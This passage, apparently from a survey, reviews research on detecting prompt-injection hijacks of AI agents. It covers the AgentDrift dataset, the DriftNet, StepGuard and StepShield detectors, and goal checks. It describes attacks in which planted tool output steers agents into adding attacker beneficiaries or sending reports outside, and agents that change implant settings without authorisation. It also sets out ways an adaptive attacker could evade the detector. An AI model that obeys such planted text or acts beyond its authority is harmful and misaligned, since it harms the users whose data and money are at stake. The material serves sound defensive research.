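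Surprisingly, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, did much better than GPT-5.4, possibly because it wrote between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens per problem while GPT-5.4 wrote about 1,200. The test may therefore understate what GPT-5.4 can do when it reasons for longer. Writing more isn't enough by itself, since another small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, wrote even more and often gave no usable answer.

The instructions also did not include a warning that the record might skip actions. When an action seemed impossible after the one before it, some models drew the wrong conclusion. In one case, GPT-OSS-20B gave every goal the same score because of such an action, although a gap in the record was the obvious explanation.

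GPT-5.4 had trouble even with complete records. In one problem, it saw every action and still got the final stack of ten blocks wrong. In the domain with the longest plans, which averaged 52 actions, it was correct 54% of the time, compared with 93% for the landmark method. A monitor can instead use an ordinary program to apply the actions one by one and give the model the resulting state.

These problems are easier than watching an office assistant in that the true goal was always on the list of possible goals and nobody had tampered with the agent's plan. A detector needs examples of steered plans to learn what they look like.

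### A label on every step

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, built a collection of 12,536 trajectories with a label on each of the 71,024 steps. There are four labels:

- Benign: the step serves the user's task.
- Injection point: the step's result contains a planted instruction that the agent later follows.
- Hijacked: the agent's action serves the attacker.
- Failed injection: the step's result contains a planted instruction that the agent refuses to follow.

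In one trajectory, the user asks the agent to apply for a loan and check the fees. The fee lookup returns a made-up policy that requires verification through an outside address, and the agent adds that address as a beneficiary. The false reviewer rule in the office example works the same way.

The 5,536 successful attacks follow three patterns. In a full hijack, every step after the injection serves the attacker. In a partial hijack, the agent follows the attacker for one or two steps, then notices and returns to the task. In a delayed execution, the agent continues normally after reading the instruction and takes a single hijacked step later. The collection also has 1,500 attacks that the agent resisted and 1,500 "hard negatives", which are benign runs that look suspicious. In one of these, an email asks the user to forward a document to the company's own audit address.

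A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote each trajectory in one go, including the agent's reasoning, the tool results and the labels, so no real agent took part. A program then rejected any trajectory that used a tool from outside its domain or put the labels in an impossible order. The researchers read 1,200 of the accepted trajectories and judged 99.6% of them correctly labelled.

They also had Llama review its own trajectories, a setup like *PlanFlip*'s, where the critic and planner shared a model. Llama rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, mostly because it judged harmless content to be suspicious. A company that used such a reviewer as a monitor would get a false alarm whenever an honest email mentioned an audit.

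### What DriftNet finds

Pinjari and Saint-Germain's *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector trained on this collection. For each step, an existing language encoder turns the tool's name, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the result into a list of numbers. DriftNet adds four numbers about any email or web addresses in the arguments, mainly whether they lie outside the user's known contacts and organisation. A small network then processes all the steps together and outputs a verdict on the whole trajectory and one of the four labels for each step.

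DriftNet has fewer than two million trained parameters, which is tiny compared with language models. It needs only the log, so it can also check agents whose models the company can't inspect.

The test set had 1,722 trajectories, 775 of them successful attacks. The table compares DriftNet with a simple statistical model that counts steps, outside addresses, risky tools and suspicious words. Overlap is the number of steps that both DriftNet and the true labels mark as hijacked, divided by the number that either marks.

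| Attack pattern | Caught by simple model | Caught by DriftNet | Exact injection point found | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full hijack | 90.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.998 |
| Partial hijack | 11.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.964 |
| Delayed execution | 17.1% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 0.936 |
| All | 57.9% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 0.979 |

DriftNet marked exactly the right set of hijacked steps in 97.0% of attacks. It must have found the first hijacked step at least that often, though the researchers don't give a separate score for this. It flagged none of the 218 resisted attacks, 2.9% of the hard negatives and 1.5% of the ordinary honest runs.

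#### What the detector may have learned instead

These scores are probably too high, because the collection contains shortcuts. Each trajectory has a fictional user with a company and contacts. In four of the five domains, most of these users appear in only one kind of trajectory because of an accident in how the generating programs ran. Someone who looked up the user and ignored what the agent did could tell attacks from other runs 86.9% of the time on the data split that DriftNet used.

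In this collection, the user's identity often determines where in a trajectory the attack enters, so it could help explain how well DriftNet labels individual steps. Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that it can't, because they say identity doesn't determine the entry point. But the attack pattern can usually be inferred from the user's identity, and the pattern nearly fixes the position. The injection comes at step 3 in 91% of full hijacks and at step 2 in almost every partial hijack and delayed execution. A detector given only the pattern could therefore locate the injection point correctly about 95% of the time.

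The email domain is a cleaner test because its 47 fictional users appear in every kind of trajectory, so knowing the user doesn't help identify an attack. DriftNet still caught 98.7% of the email attacks and flagged only 0.5% of the other email runs, which means it must have learned something besides who the user is. Some of that could be another shortcut, since 29% of all the planted texts contain the same made-up outside domain name.

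The test also gives little evidence of how well DriftNet detects new kinds of attack. Its tasks were new to DriftNet, but the attacks had the same author, aims and patterns as those in the training data. Pinjari and Saint-Germain haven't tested DriftNet on real agents or on trajectories from another model.

### How many alarms are real

Even if DriftNet performed this well in an office, most of its alarms could be false. Attacks made up 45% of the test set, and at that rate 98.2% of the alarms were real. In practice they would be much rarer. Let r be the share of runs that are attacks, d the share of attacks the detector catches and f the share of honest runs it flags. The probability that an alarm is real is

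P(attack | alarm) = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

DriftNet caught 763 of 775 attacks, so d is 0.985. It flagged 8 of 525 ordinary honest runs, so f is 0.015. For every 10,000 runs, this gives:

| Share of runs that are attacks | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 985 | 137 | 88% |
| 1% | 98 | 151 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 152 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 152 | 0.6% |

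The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only eight false alarms. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.8% to 3%. If 1% of runs are attacks, the share of alarms that are real attacks could then be between 25% and 56%.

If one run in a thousand is an attack, the detector would have to flag no more than about one honest run in a thousand for half of its alarms to be real. A test with 525 honest runs is too small to show this, because even if the detector flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.6%.

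DriftNet might also raise more false alarms in an office than it did in the test. Its false-alarm rate was highest in the web domain, at 3.9%, partly because honest browsing often involves outside addresses. Honest employees also send reports outside the company, but few of the honest runs in *AgentDrift* involve an outside recipient.

How much this matters depends on what an alarm does. If it shuts the assistant down, 151 false alarms for 98 attacks may be too many. If it only delays one email until the user confirms the recipient, the same figures may be acceptable, provided that users don't start confirming everything without looking.

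### Whether the alarm comes in time

DriftNet works on finished logs, so a company can use it to find which step to undo but not to prevent that step. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest running it on the unfinished log after each step. It would then mark the injection point, but only after the first hijacked action. In the office example, that action can be `send_ext`, after which nobody can take back the report.

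This delay is partly due to the labels. A planted instruction is labelled an injection point if the agent obeys it and a failed injection if the agent refuses. Until the agent chooses its next action, the log may not show which label applies. The best time for a check is therefore after the model requests a tool call and before the program runs it.

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter language model to make this check. A program wrote training trajectories that each contained one unsafe action. It then kept everything before that action and wrote two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it finds a safe way to continue the task. The guard had to judge the action itself, because all three versions shared the same history.

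After the first stage of training, the guard blocked too many safe actions. Zheng and colleagues then trained it further, giving more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, it judged less accurately. This weighting raised the share of tasks agents completed by up to 6.7 percentage points and the attack success rate by only 0.3 points.

On AgentDojo and a newer benchmark called AgentDyn, the guard cut the average attack success rate by 77.3%, while task completion fell by only 2.8 points. CaMeL and FIDES stopped nearly every AgentDojo attack but left many more tasks unfinished, although those results come from different models. The guard thus appears to disrupt far fewer tasks but provide weaker protection, since nearly a quarter of the attacks that would succeed without it still do. It also reads the same untrusted text as the agent, so the false rule about the reviewer could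 mislead it too.

A guard that checks every action has more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly blocked 1% of safe actions and its errors were independent, it would interrupt 9.6% of ten-step runs in which every action was safe.

#### Measuring early warning

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, measured when detectors raise the alarm. They studied coding agents that break the rules on their own, without an attacker's instruction, but the measure applies to any detector. Let s be the first step that breaks the rules. The early intervention rate is

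EIR = runs with the first alarm between steps s and s + 3 / rule-breaking runs with any alarm

One detector in their tests matched the agent's code against 847 fixed patterns. It flagged 86% of the rule-breaking runs, but its early intervention rate was 0.23, while an alarm at a random time would have scored 0.24. More than three quarters of its alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong, so it was reacting to harmless code in runs that only later broke the rules. It gave a well-timed alarm in only about 20% of the rule-breaking runs (0.86 × 0.23). A detector that judged the meaning of the actions had an early intervention rate about four times as high.

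The three-step window suits damage that builds up, such as an agent copying files one after another. It is too long for a single email, where an alarm one step late is too late to stop it. The measure also gives no credit for an alarm before step s, which is what the older work on goal recognition tried to produce. In the office example, `read_ext` is the ideal moment for a warning, but a warning there earns credit only if the person labelling the run considers `read_ext` the first wrong step.

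A detector that monitors a model's internal activity can also fire too early. In a case from *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes them without authorisation. The danger signal is already above the alarm threshold when the request arrives. The same signal appears before an agent refuses a request, so a fixed threshold would also stop agents that were about to behave well.

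### Checking the goal before the agent acts

The earliest possible check comes before the first tool call. *GIST-CMTF* (Suresh Babu and Shukla, 2026) starts from an existing filter that describes each tool by its preconditions and effects, as STRIPS does. Given a goal, the filter finds a shortest path to it and shows the agent only the next tool on that path. If the filter is given the wrong goal, it will guide the agent efficiently towards something the user didn't want.

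Their addition, goal-state inference, works out the goal from the user's request. A language model lists the possible goals with a confidence for each. Let p₁ be the highest confidence and p₂ the second highest. In the simplest version, the system asks the user what they meant if

p₁ < τ or p₁ − p₂ < δ

where the designer sets the thresholds τ and δ. For the request "take care of this email", a model might give 0.45 to drafting a reply and 0.40 to archiving the message. With δ = 0.2, the system would ask. It treats the question as one more action, whose precondition is an unclear goal and whose effect is a clear one. The designer can demand more confidence before the system shows a tool that sends or deletes something.

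Suresh Babu and Shukla ran 120 tasks on seven models. When the filter simply used the most likely goal, the agent achieved the wrong goal in 19.4% of runs. With the check, this fell to 2.5%, and the share of completed tasks rose from 80.1% to 97.0%. Most of the improvement came from ambiguous requests, where wrong goals fell from 46.8% to 2.1%. The check also led to an unnecessary question in 16.8% of the runs with a clear request.

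Stronger models gain less from the method. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 97.5% of the tasks when it could see all 32 tools and 100% with the filter and the goal check.

None of these tests included an attacker, but the design could limit one, since the filter should not show `send_ext` to an assistant that only has to send the report to the manager. The protection is weaker with an ordinary mail tool that takes the recipient as an argument, because the filter would show that tool and the attacker could still change the recipient. As Sehwag and colleagues found, attackers can also exploit the question to the user if they can add text to the reply.

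### An attacker who knows about the detector

None of these detection results comes from a test against an attacker who adapted to the detector. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge this for DriftNet. The main results for StepGuard use attacks from two existing benchmarks, and the trajectories in *StepShield* were already complete when the detectors read them. Since 2001, researchers have studied intruders who hide their steps, so this gap is surprising.

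Monitoring may become harder even without such an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

DriftNet's mistakes suggest which attacks an attacker would try first. It missed 12 attacks in the test, and in 11 of them the hijacked action, such as freezing a card or moving an email to another folder, involved no outside address. Eight of the 12 were delayed executions. In nine, the planted text contained no readable instruction, so some of these misses may be faults in the data. DriftNet gave 11 of the missed attacks a probability below 12%, so lowering the alarm threshold a little would catch almost none of them.

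A company could retrain the detector as attackers change their methods, much as Cao and colleagues' observer learned from each encounter. But the company would learn only about attacks that somebody discovers, so the detector would get better at catching similar attacks but might still miss others.

An attacker who has taken over the mailbox of one of the user's colleagues could also avoid outside addresses. The false rule could name that colleague as the reviewer, and the four address features would then be the same as in an honest run. DriftNet would have to recognise the attack from the wording of the log alone.
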